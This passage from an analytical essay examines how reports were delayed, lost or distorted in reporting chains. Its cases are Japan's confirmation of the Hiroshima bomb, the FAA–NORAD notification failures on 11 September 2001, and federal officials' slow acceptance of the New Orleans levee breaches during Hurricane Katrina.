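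Hasegawa replies that the only source for Togo's proposal is what Sakomizu told interrogators after the war. Togo remembered passing on the American message and hearing the army's objection. Right after the meeting, he sent an urgent telegram to Japan's ambassador in Moscow, asking again whether the Soviet Union would help negotiate a peace. On this reading, most ministers already believed the bomb was probably atomic but kept their existing policy, so confirmation would have changed little that day. The telegram makes Hasegawa's version more convincing because it dates from 7 August, while Sakomizu testified after everyone knew how the war had ended.

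The evidence for the next evening supports Asada better. He quotes Prime Minister Suzuki telling Sakomizu that, "Now that we know it was an atomic bomb", he would give his views on ending the war at the next day's Supreme War Council. That wording comes from Sakomizu's 1973 memoir, whose timings are inconsistent, but in the 1964 version Suzuki also hears Nishina's findings and then calls for a discussion of ending the war. So confirmation does seem to have mattered to the prime minister. Frank is more cautious than Asada about the Emperor, whom he sees as still wavering over the terms.

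The council didn't meet until the morning of 9 August because some military leaders had other commitments. Asada calls this delay "criminal", while Hasegawa takes it as a sign that the bomb had shocked the leadership less than Asada thinks. The Soviet Union declared war before the council met, so nobody can tell what it would have decided on Nishina's report alone.

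## 11 September 2001: hijack reports between air traffic control and the air defence command

On the morning of 11 September 2001, al-Qaeda terrorists hijacked four American airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in Pennsylvania. Most of the telephones worked, unlike in 1945, when Tokyo lost its lines to Hiroshima. But news of the hijackings was held up between the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the civilian agency that runs US air traffic control, and the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which defends the airspace. The 9/11 Commission (2004), the official inquiry, compared tapes, radar data and logs and found that NORAD had nine minutes' warning of the first crash and no warning of the other three.

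### Up through one organisation, down through another

The FAA's procedure assumed that the pilot of a hijacked aircraft would tell the air traffic controller by radio or set code 7500 on the transponder, which sends the aircraft's identity and altitude to controllers' radar screens. The controller would tell a supervisor at one of the FAA's regional centres, whose managers would inform headquarters in Washington. Once the FAA had confirmed the hijacking, a coordinator at headquarters would ring the military's command centre in the Pentagon, which would ask the Secretary of Defense's office for approval. The order would then go from NORAD headquarters in Colorado to a regional headquarters in Florida, then to the Northeast Air Defense Sector (NEADS) in Rome, New York, and then to an air base. On 11 September, news of the hijackings reached FAA headquarters partly through the agency's national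 command centre in Herndon, Virginia.

That makes at least nine links, compared with six between a company on the Somme and Haig. The length mattered less for the hijackings planners expected, because the fighter would only follow five miles behind the airliner and watch it. They assumed a visible aircraft, hijackers who wanted to land, and enough time for every level to do its part. Controllers, FAA management and the military also had little recent practice at working together on a hijacking. The last one to involve all three was in 1993, according to the 9/11 Commission's June 2004 staff statement, *Improvising a Homeland Defense*.

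The table shows how long the news of each hijacking took to reach NEADS.

| Flight | Likely takeover | Controllers suspect a hijacking | NEADS hears | Crash | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | 8:14 | 8:25 | 8:38 | 8:46, North Tower | 9 minutes |
| United 175 | 8:42–8:46 | 8:53 | 9:03 | 9:03, South Tower | None |
| American 77 | 8:51–8:54 | About 9:20 | 9:34, but only that it is missing | 9:37, Pentagon | None of a hijacking |
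| United 93 | 9:28 | 9:32 | 10:07 | 10:03, Pennsylvania | None |

If NORAD counts as the outside party that needed to know, the recognition lag for American 11 was 11 minutes and the notification lag was 13. For United 93, the recognition lag was only four minutes, but the notification lag was 35. Controllers recognised this fourth hijacking quickly because everybody at the FAA knew by then what a hijacking might lead to, but the link to the military had not improved.

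### Boston calls the air force

At 8:25 a controller at the FAA's Boston Center heard a man on American 11's frequency telling people not to move, and realised it was a hijacking. The centre's managers told the FAA's command centre in Herndon, Virginia, at 8:28, and Herndon told FAA headquarters at 8:32. Security staff at headquarters were already discussing the hijacking with the New England regional office, but nobody rang the Pentagon to ask for fighters.

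Boston didn't wait for them and at 8:34 tried to reach the military through an FAA facility on Cape Cod. It also tried a fighter base in Atlantic City, not knowing that the base no longer kept aircraft on alert. At 8:37:52 it got through to NEADS, where staff first asked whether this was real or an exercise. Colonel Robert Marr, the commander at NEADS, put two fighters at Otis air base in Massachusetts on standby and called General Larry Arnold in Florida. Arnold recalled telling Marr to launch the fighters and "get authorities later", which meant that the military also skipped part of its own procedure.

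This bypass channel gave NORAD its only useful warning of any of the four hijackings, but the warning wasn't enough. The order to take off came at 8:46, and the fighters left the ground at 8:53, after American 11 had hit the tower. If Boston had reached NEADS at 8:25 and everything else had taken just as long, the fighters would have taken off at about 8:40, with under seven minutes to cover 153 miles. They would also have needed a target, but the hijackers had switched off the transponder, and the officer directing the fighters complained that he didn't know where to send them. The fighters actually circled off Long Island until 9:13 and reached Manhattan at 9:25.

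Boston took much longer to decipher an earlier transmission, at 8:24, in which the hijacker said "We have some planes". The controller couldn't make out the words, so a manager asked a specialist to listen to the tape. Boston confirmed to Herndon and the regional office that the hijacker had said "planes", plural, at 9:05, two minutes after a plane hit the second tower on live television.

### Two reports that stayed inside the FAA

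The pilots of United 175 reported a suspicious transmission at about 8:42, just before hijackers took over their own aircraft. The New York controller responsible for their flight was also searching for American 11, so he didn't notice until 8:51 that United 175's transponder code had changed. At about 8:55 a manager tried to tell the regional managers about a second hijacking, but they were discussing a hijacked aircraft, presumably American 11, and refused to be disturbed. New York Center reported the second hijacking to Herndon just after 9:01 and to NEADS at 9:03, at about the moment of impact.

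American 77 disappeared from the screens at Indianapolis Center at 8:56. The controller didn't know about the other hijackings and reasonably concluded that the aircraft had suffered a serious failure and crashed. As with the dead line at the dam, the conclusion depended on how likely each explanation seemed beforehand, and the news from Boston would have changed that assessment.

Indianapolis therefore asked the air force to look for wreckage, and at 9:09 it reported the loss of contact to its regional office, which took 15 minutes to tell headquarters. The aircraft had reappeared on Indianapolis's radar at 9:05, flying east, but the staff searching for it were looking west and south-west, along its planned route. It flew towards Washington for 36 minutes without anybody tracking it. Controllers at Dulles airport spotted a fast, unidentified aircraft at 9:32.

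### The aircraft that wasn't there

At 9:21 Boston Center called NEADS with a new report that American 11 was still in the air and heading for Washington. American 11 had hit the North Tower 35 minutes earlier, but the caller thought a different aircraft had hit it.

Boston had got the report that American 11 was still flying from FAA headquarters, and the 9/11 Commission couldn't trace it any further. The mistake is easier to understand because American 11 had no working transponder, controllers had lost it from radar, and early reports spoke of a small plane hitting the tower. American Airlines headquarters didn't learn until 9:16 that the aircraft was theirs. Miles Kara, who worked on the Commission's staff, later suggested in *What's New Archive 2011* (2011) that an exchange at 8:43 may have contributed, because New York controllers then understood that the aircraft was still at 29,000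 feet. In *9-11*, he also describes a call at 8:52 in which New York Center had lost the target and was astonished to hear that a plane had hit the World Trade Center. This explains how a plane lost from radar could come to be reported as still flying, but it doesn't identify who at headquarters made that mistake.

The technician at NEADS sensibly asked whether American 11 was still in the air, whether it was a hijacked aircraft and whether it was heading for Washington. The caller said yes to all three, but this only repeated the report. The caller had also offered to try to confirm the aircraft's identity, which hinted at doubt. The mission crew commander at NEADS passed the report to his superior without that hint, saying plainly that American 11 was airborne. This uncertainty absorption took one relay and about half a minute.

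At about 9:30 an officer running a Pentagon conference call announced that it had "just been confirmed" that American 11 was heading for the capital. NORAD also confirmed it, but was relaying the same mistaken information from the FAA, and nobody from the FAA was on the line to object. This is the kind of circular reporting NATO warns about.

At 9:23 NEADS responded to the false report of an aircraft coming south from New York by ordering the fighters at Langley air base in Virginia to take off. They were airborne at 9:30. The mission crew commander wanted them near Baltimore, between the reported aircraft and Washington, but American 77 was coming from the west. A separate misunderstanding then sent the fighters over the Atlantic. The order gave no distance or position for the target, and a standard flight plan seemed to tell the pilots to fly due east for 60 miles. The lead pilot and the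 local controller thought this replaced the original order. When American 77 hit the Pentagon, the fighters were about 150 miles away.

No one had told the fighter pilots why they were flying. When their leader saw the Pentagon burning, he thought of a Russian cruise missile launched from the sea.

The false report did help NEADS learn that American 77 was missing. At the suggestion of Boston's military liaison, NEADS called Washington Center at 9:34 to ask about American 11, and a manager there mentioned that the FAA had lost American 77 too. Nobody had called NEADS about it during the search. Two minutes later Boston called again about the unidentified aircraft, which was by then six miles from the White House, leaving the military one or two minutes to react.

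At 9:41 Boston reported another possible hijacking, Delta 1989. This was a reasonable guess, because the flight, like both aircraft that hit the World Trade Center, was a Boeing 767 on a transcontinental route from Boston. Its transponder stayed on, and it landed safely in Cleveland. NEADS tracked it and ordered fighters from Ohio and Michigan to intercept it while knowing nothing about United 93.

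Two of these four reports from Boston were right and two were wrong, which shows that a fast channel can carry errors as quickly as facts. The false report about American 11 came down to Boston from headquarters, so using the official route instead of skipping levels would have offered no obvious protection against it. The reporting chain lacked an independent check of whether anyone could see the aircraft on radar. Launching fighters on a doubtful report was fairly low-risk because they could turn round, but shooting at an airliner would have needed much better evidence.

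### United 93

United 93 left Newark at 8:42, more than 40 minutes late. After the second tower was hit, Boston asked Herndon to tell aircraft across the country to tighten cockpit security, but the 9/11 Commission found no evidence that Herndon did so. United Airlines sent the flight its own warning about cockpit intrusion at 9:24, four minutes before the hijackers attacked.

The controller at Cleveland Center heard sounds of a struggle on the radio, then screaming. He called the aircraft, got no answer, and asked other pilots what they had heard. At 9:32 a voice told the passengers to stay seated because there was a bomb on board. The controller understood but pretended not to, and asked the speaker to repeat it slowly. He told his supervisor, and by 9:34, two minutes after the transmission, the news had reached FAA headquarters through Herndon.

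At about 9:36 Cleveland asked Herndon whether anybody had requested fighters, and offered to contact a nearby military base itself. Herndon replied that people well above them had to make that decision and were working on it. Boston had faced the same choice an hour earlier and had called the military directly, without asking permission first.

A manager at Herndon kept executives at headquarters informed about United 93 from 9:34 until 10:08. Cleveland lost the plane's transponder signal at 9:41, found it again on basic radar and followed it as it turned east and then south. At 9:42 Herndon learned from television that a plane had hit the Pentagon, and its operations manager, Ben Sliney, ordered every aircraft in the country to land. About 4,500 did so without incident. Nobody had ever given such an order, which makes it harder to argue that the FAA couldn't make a large decision quickly.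 At 9:46 Herndon told headquarters that United 93 was 29 minutes from Washington.

Three minutes later, and 13 minutes after Cleveland's question, Herndon asked headquarters whether it wanted to think about scrambling aircraft. "Oh, God, I don't know," the person at headquarters said. Herndon said somebody would probably have to decide within the next ten minutes, and headquarters replied that everybody had just left the room.

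At 9:53 a member of staff at headquarters told Herndon that Peter Challan, the deputy director for air traffic services, was talking to Monte Belger, the FAA's acting deputy head, about fighters. Neither man could remember the conversation, and Belger later said he didn't think it had happened. The tape proves that somebody reported the conversation, but not that it took place. In any case, nobody at headquarters asked the military for help or told it what the FAA knew.

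Passengers had meanwhile begun to fight back. At 10:01 Herndon passed on a report that another pilot had seen the aircraft rocking its wings. It crashed in Pennsylvania at 10:03:11, about 125 miles from Washington. At 10:07 Cleveland's military liaison called NEADS about the hijacking and gave the last known position of an aircraft that had already crashed. NEADS searched for it on radar and at about 10:15 asked Washington Center about it. Washington Center said it was "down". NEADS took this to mean that it had landed, and learned otherwise only after asking when.

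If Cleveland had called NEADS about United 93 at 9:36, NEADS would have learned of the hijacking 27 minutes before the crash instead of four minutes after it. It's less clear that this would have protected Washington if the passengers hadn't acted. The 9/11 Commission estimates that the aircraft would have reached the city between 10:13 and 10:23. The Langley fighters were there by about 10:00, but as late as 10:10 their pilots were under instructions not to shoot. An earlier call might also have led to an earlier decision on whether they could shoot. NORAD officials maintained that they would have stopped the aircraft, but the notice they actually got would have left them 6 to 16 minutes to find it, obtain permission and intercept it. The Commission doubted that they could have done so.

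### Three conference calls

The FAA, the Defense Department and the White House each had a conference call running by 9:30. None of the calls included the right people from both the FAA and the military before 10:00.

The FAA's conference call began at about 9:20. An officer from the Pentagon's command centre joined it but listened only occasionally, because the information was sporadic and he had other work. The White House ran a video conference that senior FAA officials joined from 9:40, but no information from it reached the Pentagon's command centre in the first hour. One participant remembered the calls as "competing venues" for making decisions.

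The Pentagon's call mattered most for NORAD. When it opened at 9:29, the officer in charge asked the FAA for an update and got no answer, because nobody had added the FAA to the call. Operators then tried to add it, but they had faulty equipment and couldn't find the right secure telephone numbers. NORAD asked three times before 10:03 whether the FAA was on the call. An FAA representative joined at 10:17, 48 minutes after the start and 14 minutes after the last crash. (The times for this call may be off by about three minutes.) Even then the link was barely useful, because the representative had no responsibility for hijackings, no access to decision-makers and none of the information that senior FAA officials had.

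Faulty equipment was partly responsible for the break in communication, but other lines worked. Boston had reached NEADS with an ordinary call, and the Secret Service had an open line to FAA headquarters throughout. The FAA told the Secret Service about United 93, the Secret Service told the White House, and the White House told the Pentagon at about 10:03. At 10:07 NORAD's representative on the Pentagon's conference call still had no indication that a hijacked aircraft was heading for Washington.

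The Secret Service's line also carried errors. The information on it probably came from an FAA display that showed United 93's projected position rather than its last radar position. Between 10:10 and 10:15 a military aide told Vice President Dick Cheney that the aircraft was 80 miles away, and a few minutes later that it was 60 miles away. Both times, Cheney authorised fighters to engage it, at least seven minutes after it had crashed.

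Information was also lost as Cheney's shootdown order passed down the chain. The order reached NEADS as a chat message at 10:31, but commanders there didn't pass it to the pilots because they weren't sure what it meant or how the pilots should carry it out. At 10:39 Cheney told Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld that the pilots had the order and, as he understood it, had already shot down a couple of aircraft, but the pilots had not received the order or shot down any aircraft.

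The Secret Service had also asked directly for fighters from Andrews air base, outside Washington. Those that took off from 10:42 onwards had orders that left the decision to shoot to the lead pilot. There is no evidence that NORAD headquarters or the Pentagon's command centre knew about them that morning, so two groups of armed fighters were circling the capital under different rules. Any rule that allows such direct calls must also ensure that the people bypassed are told what action has resulted.

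### Correcting the timeline

In May 2003, NORAD officials testified that the FAA had told NEADS about United 93 at 9:16 and American 77 at 9:24, and that the Langley fighters had taken off in response to one or both. By that account, the military would have had 47 minutes to respond to United 93 and 14 to respond to American 77.

The tapes and logs contradict this account. At 9:16 United 93 was flying normally and would not be hijacked for another 12 minutes. A log entry from that minute gives a United tail number, but it belongs to United 175. The 9:24 entry reads "American Airlines #N334AA hijacked", and N334AA was the tail number of American 11, the plane wrongly reported as still airborne. Anyone who later read these entries without looking up the tail numbers could easily have matched them to the wrong flights, especially since American 11 had crashed long before 9:24.

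A misread log doesn't fully explain why no public timeline from the FAA or the Defense Department mentioned the phantom flight, which appears on tapes at NEADS and at FAA centres, and in logs at three levels of NORAD. Embarrassment is an obvious possible motive, because the official version made the Langley launch look like a logical response to a real hijacking. But that version also hurt the military, since it left people asking why fighters with so much warning had arrived too late.

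The 9/11 Commission concluded that the inaccurate accounts had drawn attention away from the more important question of whether the military could get timely and accurate information from its own sources. The accounts also overstated how much the FAA had been able to tell the military. The Commission did not blame the staff at NEADS or the FAA's centres, who had improvised a response to something they had never trained for. It was more critical of those above them, and found no evidence that NORAD's top commanders had coordinated with their counterparts at FAA headquarters.

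The recordings left some disputes unresolved, including whether President George W. Bush had given permission to shoot before Cheney gave the order. Cheney said he had based his order on an earlier call with Bush, and Bush remembered such a conversation. The logs and notes from the White House shelter are incomplete and contain no record of it. The first written mention of permission to shoot is a note by Bush's press secretary at 10:20, after Cheney had given the order.

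## Hurricane Katrina, 2005: levee reports filed as unconfirmed

Hurricane Katrina came ashore in Louisiana on the morning of Monday, 29 August 2005, and several levees around New Orleans failed. Most of the metropolitan area lies below sea level, and water covered about 80% of the city, in places 20 feet deep. News of the levee failures reached Washington that morning and kept arriving all day, but senior officials there didn't accept it until Tuesday. On 11 September 2001, by contrast, news of three of the four hijackings reached the air defence command too late to be of any use.

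Part of the difficulty was that water can get past a levee in two ways. Overtopping stops once the storm surge drops, but a breach lets lake water pour in until the city and the lake are level. *A Failure of Initiative*, the House committee's report on its investigation of the response, calls confirmation of the breaches perhaps the most important piece of information in the disaster, because it meant that everybody had to leave the city. Unlike the bomb at Hiroshima, a breach was an event officials had imagined beforehand. The day before landfall, government analysts had concluded that a storm of the strength then forecast would probably cause severe flooding, levee breaches or both.

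### From the levees to Washington

City and parish officials reported to the state's emergency operations centre in Baton Rouge. From there, news went to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), then the Homeland Security Operations Center (HSOC) in Washington, then Michael Chertoff, the Secretary of Homeland Security, and the White House. FEMA and the HSOC were both part of Chertoff's Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Katrina was the HSOC's first major public test, according to *Lack of Situational Awareness*, a chapter of the Senate committee's report on the hurricane.

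The operations centre also had ways to get information from outside the usual reporting chain. The Weather Service's parent agency and the Defense Department both had desks there. Two DHS advisers in Louisiana also sent the centre reports, Louis Dabdoub from New Orleans and David Hunter from a state police centre in Baton Rouge. But neither Matthew Broderick, who ran the operations centre, nor his deputy, Frank DiFalco, knew the two men were there. Broderick acknowledged that nobody had drawn up a plan for following the hurricane, although such plans existed for events like the Super Bowl.

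The storm cut local communications first. Water began to enter Jackson Barracks, the Louisiana National Guard's headquarters, at 6:00 a.m., and by late morning it was 8 to 10 feet deep. The Guard had to abandon its operations centre and set up again at the Superdome, the city's stadium. According to the levee chapter of *A Failure of Initiative*, the state held its last conference call at 7:30 a.m., before it lost communications. When the state's coordinator asked whether the flooding was confirmed, a parish deputy sheriff said yes, and that whitecaps surrounded his building. By 10:22 the emergency call centres for Orleans and St. Bernard parishes had both shut down. The local commander of the Army Corps of Engineers, which had built the levees, also had few working communications links. The levee boards had no warning system, and the Orleans board had pulled its patrols into shelter.

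Some links survived, and people improvised others. Emergency calls reached the state centre in Baton Rouge, where a Wildlife and Fisheries official found a way to map them for rescue crews. By Monday evening nine Coast Guard helicopters were flying over New Orleans. The crew of a larger Coast Guard aircraft could talk to all of them and connect some of their calls, through St. Louis, to telephone lines almost anywhere in the country, but not in Baton Rouge, where the governor and FEMA's director were.

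### A day of reports

The table gives the main reports in Central Time, which is an hour behind Washington.

| Time | Report | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 8:14 a.m. | The Weather Service in New Orleans reports a levee breach on the Industrial Canal | Unclear whether the operations centre did |
| 9:00 | Dabdoub reports major flooding and people trapped in attics | Operations centre |
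| 10:13 | White House staff circulate a report of a breach | Senior White House aides |
| 10:41 | A Transportation Security Administration brief cites the Weather Service on a broken levee | Operations centre |
| About 11:00 | Governor Kathleen Blanco says she thinks the levees have held | FEMA, DHS and the White House, by video call |
| 12:51 p.m. | The Coast Guard reports a breach | Operations centre |
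| 1:14 | A DHS adviser passes on firefighters' report of a breach on the 17th Street Canal | Sent to the operations centre |
| 5:00 | The operations centre reports that the levees have apparently held | DHS leaders and the White House |
| 5:00 and 6:00 | Marty Bahamonde of FEMA flies over the city and sees the 17th Street breach | FEMA's director, by telephone |
| 9:30 | The operations centre issues a spot report on his flights | DHS leaders, by e-mail; the White House at 11:02 |
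| Tuesday, 5:00 a.m. | The operations centre reports the breaches in its morning summary | The White House, which accepts them at about 5:33 |

The first row is uncertain because DHS refused to give the Senate committee the e-mails from the weather desk. Broderick suggested his staff may have missed the Weather Service's warnings because local offices had issued them. He didn't know whether anybody at the centre was responsible for watching those offices during a hurricane.

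White House staff had seen a report of a breach by mid-morning. According to *Government Response*, the Senate committee's chapter on the White House, the recipients of the 10:13 message included homeland security adviser Frances Townsend, her deputy Kenneth Rapuano, and deputy chief of staff Joe Hagin. The message described a reported breach and rising water in the Ninth Ward, the district beside the Industrial Canal.

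More than a dozen reports of breaches or serious flooding circulated before 5 p.m., but not all of them were independent. The Weather Service's 8:14 warning told people to expect three to eight feet of water from the breach, according to a senator who read it out at a hearing (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Hurricane Katrina*, 2007). The Transportation Security Administration repeated the figure as a possibility. By 12:51 the Coast Guard was reporting as fact that a breach was sending three to eight feet of water into the Ninth Ward. The matching figures suggest that all three reports came from one forecast.

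The early reports about the 17th Street Canal also overlapped, since at least three came from firefighters. Someone wary of circular reporting might therefore have counted two main sources instead of a dozen. But those two sources described breaches on different canals, and calls from people in attics and on roofs made both more believable.

Blanco's statement was the main evidence that the levees had held. When Hagin asked about them during FEMA's daily video call at 11:00, she replied that she had heard an unconfirmed report. She said "I think we have not breached the levee", then repeated it without the "I think": "We have not breached the levee". She added that this could change, and described people swimming in water eight to ten feet deep. Nobody from New Orleans appears to have been on the call to correct her. The state police issued a report of a breach on the 17th Street Canal, also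 at 11:00. The Senate committee couldn't establish when Blanco learned of her mistake or whether she told the others.

### Five hours old by design

The operations centre issued situation reports at 5 a.m. and 5 p.m. FEMA had to submit its part three hours before each report, and its staff had an internal deadline two hours before that. Anything that came through FEMA was therefore at least five hours old when the report appeared. News that missed the noon deadline had to wait for the 5 a.m. report. If news is equally likely to arrive at any hour, the delay ranges from 5 to 17 hours and averages 11. The deadlines were in the right order, but the waiting-time formula for reporting chains implies that staggering them saves time only if the gaps between them are short.

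This schedule may have given Blanco's statement too much weight, because she spoke shortly before FEMA's noon deadline and the reports from the Coast Guard and the firefighters came after that deadline. But the deadlines don't fully excuse the omission. The Transportation Security Administration's brief reached the operations centre at 10:41, and the Coast Guard's report went directly to the centre four hours before the situation report.

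The operations centre had already told the White House that there were no reports of levee failures. *A Failure of Initiative* lists this message in its document log at about 1:20 p.m. (the log's times appear to be Eastern). The message was wrong, because the Coast Guard's report had arrived half an hour earlier. At 5 p.m. the centre went from citing a lack of reports to citing reports that the levees were sound, writing that "preliminary reports indicate the levees in New Orleans have not been breached", though an assessment was still pending. This statement may have grown out of the earlier message or out of Blanco's remark, the only claim the Senate's investigators could find that the levees had held.

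The reassuring sentence about the levees was on page 1 of the situation report. The news that New Orleans had flooded was on page 13, without the depth of the water or any mention of people on roofs.

This was the last report Chertoff received that day, and he went to bed believing that the levees had held. He later recalled that the situation was "still being assessed", so he had received the qualification but still took the report as good news.

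### Spot reports against situation reports

Bahamonde, who worked in public affairs, was FEMA's only official in New Orleans. He was in the city's emergency centre at about 11 a.m. when the first report of the 17th Street breach came in, and he later saw from a Coast Guard helicopter that the report was accurate. The Coast Guard had taken him up because its officers thought he had a direct line to the White House and could get the news there faster. His line was to Michael Brown, FEMA's director. Bahamonde testified that Brown listened to his account, asked no questions, thanked him and said he would call the White House.

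The operations centre e-mailed breaking news in spot reports between situation reports. The 6:35 p.m. spot report relayed information from the Corps of Engineers about a "small breach" at the 17th Street Canal and another breach elsewhere. The 9:30 report contained Bahamonde's observations: a quarter-mile breach, at least two-thirds of the city under water, and bodies floating in the water. A third, at 10:47, gave an estimate, based on remote-sensing images and census data, that the flooding had affected 136,000 homes.

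The 9:30 report went to the deputy secretary, Michael Jackson, the department's chief of staff, John Wood, and Chertoff's briefing staff, among others. Few of the DHS witnesses remembered seeing any of the three reports that night. Chertoff didn't use e-mail, and nobody at the operations centre telephoned him. He later criticised FEMA's acting deputy director, Patrick Rhode, for e-mailing Bahamonde's findings to Jackson late at night. Chertoff wrote that Rhode should have told the operations centre, because it could reach him and Jackson by telephone at any hour. But the centre had issued its own report on the flights 35 minutes before Rhode sent his e-mail.

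Witnesses also told the Senate committee that they regarded situation reports as more authoritative than spot reports. This is sensible when staff have had time to compare sources and remove mistakes. On Monday evening, however, it meant trusting older information over newer. Broderick said that the 6:35 spot report wouldn't have excited him, because the 5 p.m. situation report had reported no breaches. The 6:35 report should have made him doubt the situation report.

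White House officials reacted similarly to Bahamonde's account. Rapuano told House investigators that an earlier Corps report hadn't confirmed a breach, that "this was just Marty's observation", and that overtopping is hard to tell from a breach. The last point is reasonable for someone looking at a flooded street, but weaker when the observer has flown over the levee and seen the gap.

The information that finally convinced the White House was older than Bahamonde's. The operations centre copied the description of the breaches in its 5 a.m. situation report on Tuesday word for word from a Weather Service report issued at 4 p.m. on Monday, an hour before his first flight. The centre had received that report on Monday, and its Defense Department desk forwarded it to the Pentagon at 5:25 p.m., or at 4:25 if a footnote that gives the time as Eastern is right. If it was 4:25, the centre had the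 correct information before it issued Monday's mistaken situation report. By Tuesday morning the description was 13 hours old, but it now appeared in a document that officials trusted.

The House committee counts 11 hours between Bahamonde's account, which it puts at 7 p.m., and the White House's acceptance of the breach. If 7 p.m. is Central Time, the interval was closer to ten and a half hours. His account took about four hours to reach the White House as a spot report, then stayed unconfirmed for another six and a half hours. The delay was more than 19 hours if measured from the 10:13 a.m. message among White House staff.

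The mistake about when the levees broke lasted much longer. On Friday, President George W. Bush still said they had broken on Tuesday. In January 2006, nearly five months after the storm, DiFalco told investigators that he didn't know whether they had broken on Monday. People who first heard of the breaches on Tuesday seem to have assumed that the levees had broken that day.

### A higher standard for bad news

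The one report Broderick believed on Monday was television coverage of people drinking beer and celebrating in the streets of New Orleans, which he took as a sign that the city had escaped the worst. He told the Senate's investigators that this coverage was all he had personally seen of the city. That evening CNN also broadcast Jeanne Meserve's report that water had reached the eaves of the houses in one neighbourhood. DHS officials said they were wary of media reports because early ones are often outdated or wrong, but Broderick didn't apply this caution to the coverage of the celebrations.

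A street party in the French Quarter was poor evidence that the levees had held. The state's later reports listed the Quarter among the few areas that hadn't flooded, so people could have celebrated there either way. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Broderick initially put the chance of a levee failure at 50%. If television crews would find a street party 90% of the time when the levees hold and 80% of the time when they fail, seeing one lowers the chance of failure only to 47%. If they would find water up to the eaves 10% of the time when the levees hold and 90% of the time when they fail, seeing that raises the chance to 90%.

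Officials required stronger evidence for warnings of a breach than for reassurances. Unequal standards of proof can be justified, but missing a breach would do far more harm than a false alarm, which was a reason to act on warnings with weaker evidence than they would need to accept reassurances.

Officials had a different objection to each warning. DiFalco noted that Bahamonde worked in public affairs and asked what the engineers thought. The 6:35 spot report came from the engineers, but Chertoff dismissed it as tentative and pointed out that it gave no indication the "small breach" was beyond repair. Broderick wondered whether anybody had counted the 136,000 houses. Most of these were fair questions about a single report, but the reports together answered some of them. Bahamonde had seen the breach that the engineers described, and the images showed how far the water had spread.

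Several officials also considered flooding normal after a hurricane. Broderick called the reports "normal, typical hurricane background stuff". When investigators later showed him a newspaper photograph of a rescue in chest-deep water, he said it could show one flooded house surrounded by dry ones. Chertoff argued that an e-mail to his chief of staff on Monday evening mentioned extensive flooding but no breach, and that only a breach would have been extraordinary. The distinction is real, but nobody had to wait for a formal report to make it, because if the water was still rising after the surge had dropped, overtopping couldn't be the cause.

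The caution was partly justified, because false reports were circulating. On Tuesday morning, DHS watch officers told the White House that martial law had reportedly been declared in two parishes. About two hours later, they corrected this to a "law enforcement emergency". An operations centre that forwarded every rumour as fact would soon lose its readers' trust. But the DHS centre could have forwarded the levee reports with their sources, marked as unconfirmed, as the Senate committee suggests it should have done with media reports later in the week.

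Those later reports concerned the New Orleans Convention Center, where people had gathered without enough food or water. A National Guard patrol found about 15,000 people there on Wednesday, and television reporters described the crowd that night. When a radio interviewer asked Chertoff about it on Thursday, he at first suggested that it might be a rumour. Broderick said his staff had confused the Convention Center with the Superdome.

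Broderick then sent Wendell Shingler, the head of the Federal Protective Service, to check. By Broderick's account, Shingler reported on Thursday evening that about 1,000 people were there, with food, water and police. A DHS briefing for the White House repeated the figure of 1,000 early on Friday, but by midday DHS was reporting 25,000. Shingler remembered the episode differently, but the committee found that his account conflicted with the documents and other witnesses. If Broderick is right, the official sent to settle the question reported at most one-fifteenth of the actual number, and his figure reached the White House after less questioning than the television pictures had received.

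### The officials' defence

With some justification, DHS officials blamed FEMA, and Brown in particular, for not telling them what his agency knew. Between 8:36 and 9:19 a.m., FEMA staff e-mailed one another that the Industrial Canal levee had failed and that people were trapped in attics. By 10:51, FEMA's deputy director of response had received Bahamonde's report that firefighters had found a 20-foot breach at 17th Street. The Senate committee found no evidence that anyone forwarded these messages to the operations centre, although DHS never gave the committee the e-mails from FEMA's desk there.

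Brown testified that he didn't call Chertoff on Monday because it "would have wasted my time". He preferred to go straight to the White House, as he had during the 2004 Florida hurricanes, when he asked its officials to keep DHS out of his way. This cut out Chertoff, who as Secretary had the authority to speed up the federal response. Boston's controllers also skipped levels on 11 September, but only after telling headquarters about the hijacking.

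It's unclear how much the White House learned from Brown. He told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that he had probably spoken to Hagin on Monday evening and described a worst-case flood, but couldn't recall saying that the levees had broken. In an interview two weeks later, he said more definitely that Hagin had known of the breach by about 6 p.m. that Monday. An e-mail the White House chief of staff sent that night shows that Hagin was passing on Brown's reports, but it doesn't show what was in them. Rapuano wouldn't confirm Brown's account.

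Brown answered DHS's criticism by pointing out that the department had taken part in FEMA's video calls. A senior watch officer from the operations centre did monitor the 11 a.m. call, in which FEMA's coordinator for Louisiana said the state was "pretty much inundated". The centre also credited FEMA as the source of nine of its spot reports on Monday, so the charge that FEMA had cut it off is too strong. Broderick believed FEMA was deliberately limiting its reports. The Senate committee accepted this about Brown himself but found no independent evidence that his staff did the same.

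The officials' other explanation was that conflicting reports had created a "fog of war". The Senate committee replies in *Lack of Situational Awareness* that the reports disagreed about the size of the catastrophe, not about whether there was one. This is mostly persuasive. One report described a 20-foot breach and another a quarter-mile breach, but water would keep flowing through either. Blanco's statement did contradict other reports about the levees, though even she described a serious flood. The committee's reply is less persuasive for somebody trying to tell overtopping from a breach, since many of the reports described only flooding. Even so, at least two reports of a breach had reached the operations centre by 12:51 p.m., and staff there could have passed on the conflicting reports without first resolving the contradiction.

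Louisiana officials had better reason to complain of confusion. Their situation reports grew from nine pages on Sunday to 75 by Wednesday evening. Their operations chief, William Doran, testified that the volume of information quickly overwhelmed his staff as they tried to sort true from false.

### How much the broken links explain

The damage to communications mattered most because it limited what people in Louisiana knew. New Orleans was not on the video call, so nobody from the city could correct Blanco. According to *A Failure of Initiative*, the New Orleans police didn't know that water was entering the central part of the city until very late on Monday, when off-duty officers telephoned from their homes near the 17th Street and London Avenue canals. The city's emergency centre had heard about the 17th Street breach at about 11 a.m., most of a day earlier.

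Broken links also made the breaches harder to measure. At about 3 p.m. the Corps commander went out to look, but wind, debris and water forced him back. He could see by then that the flooding was catastrophic, but he didn't get a helicopter until 9 a.m. on Tuesday. Better equipment might have given Washington an engineer's estimate on Monday evening, as DiFalco wanted.

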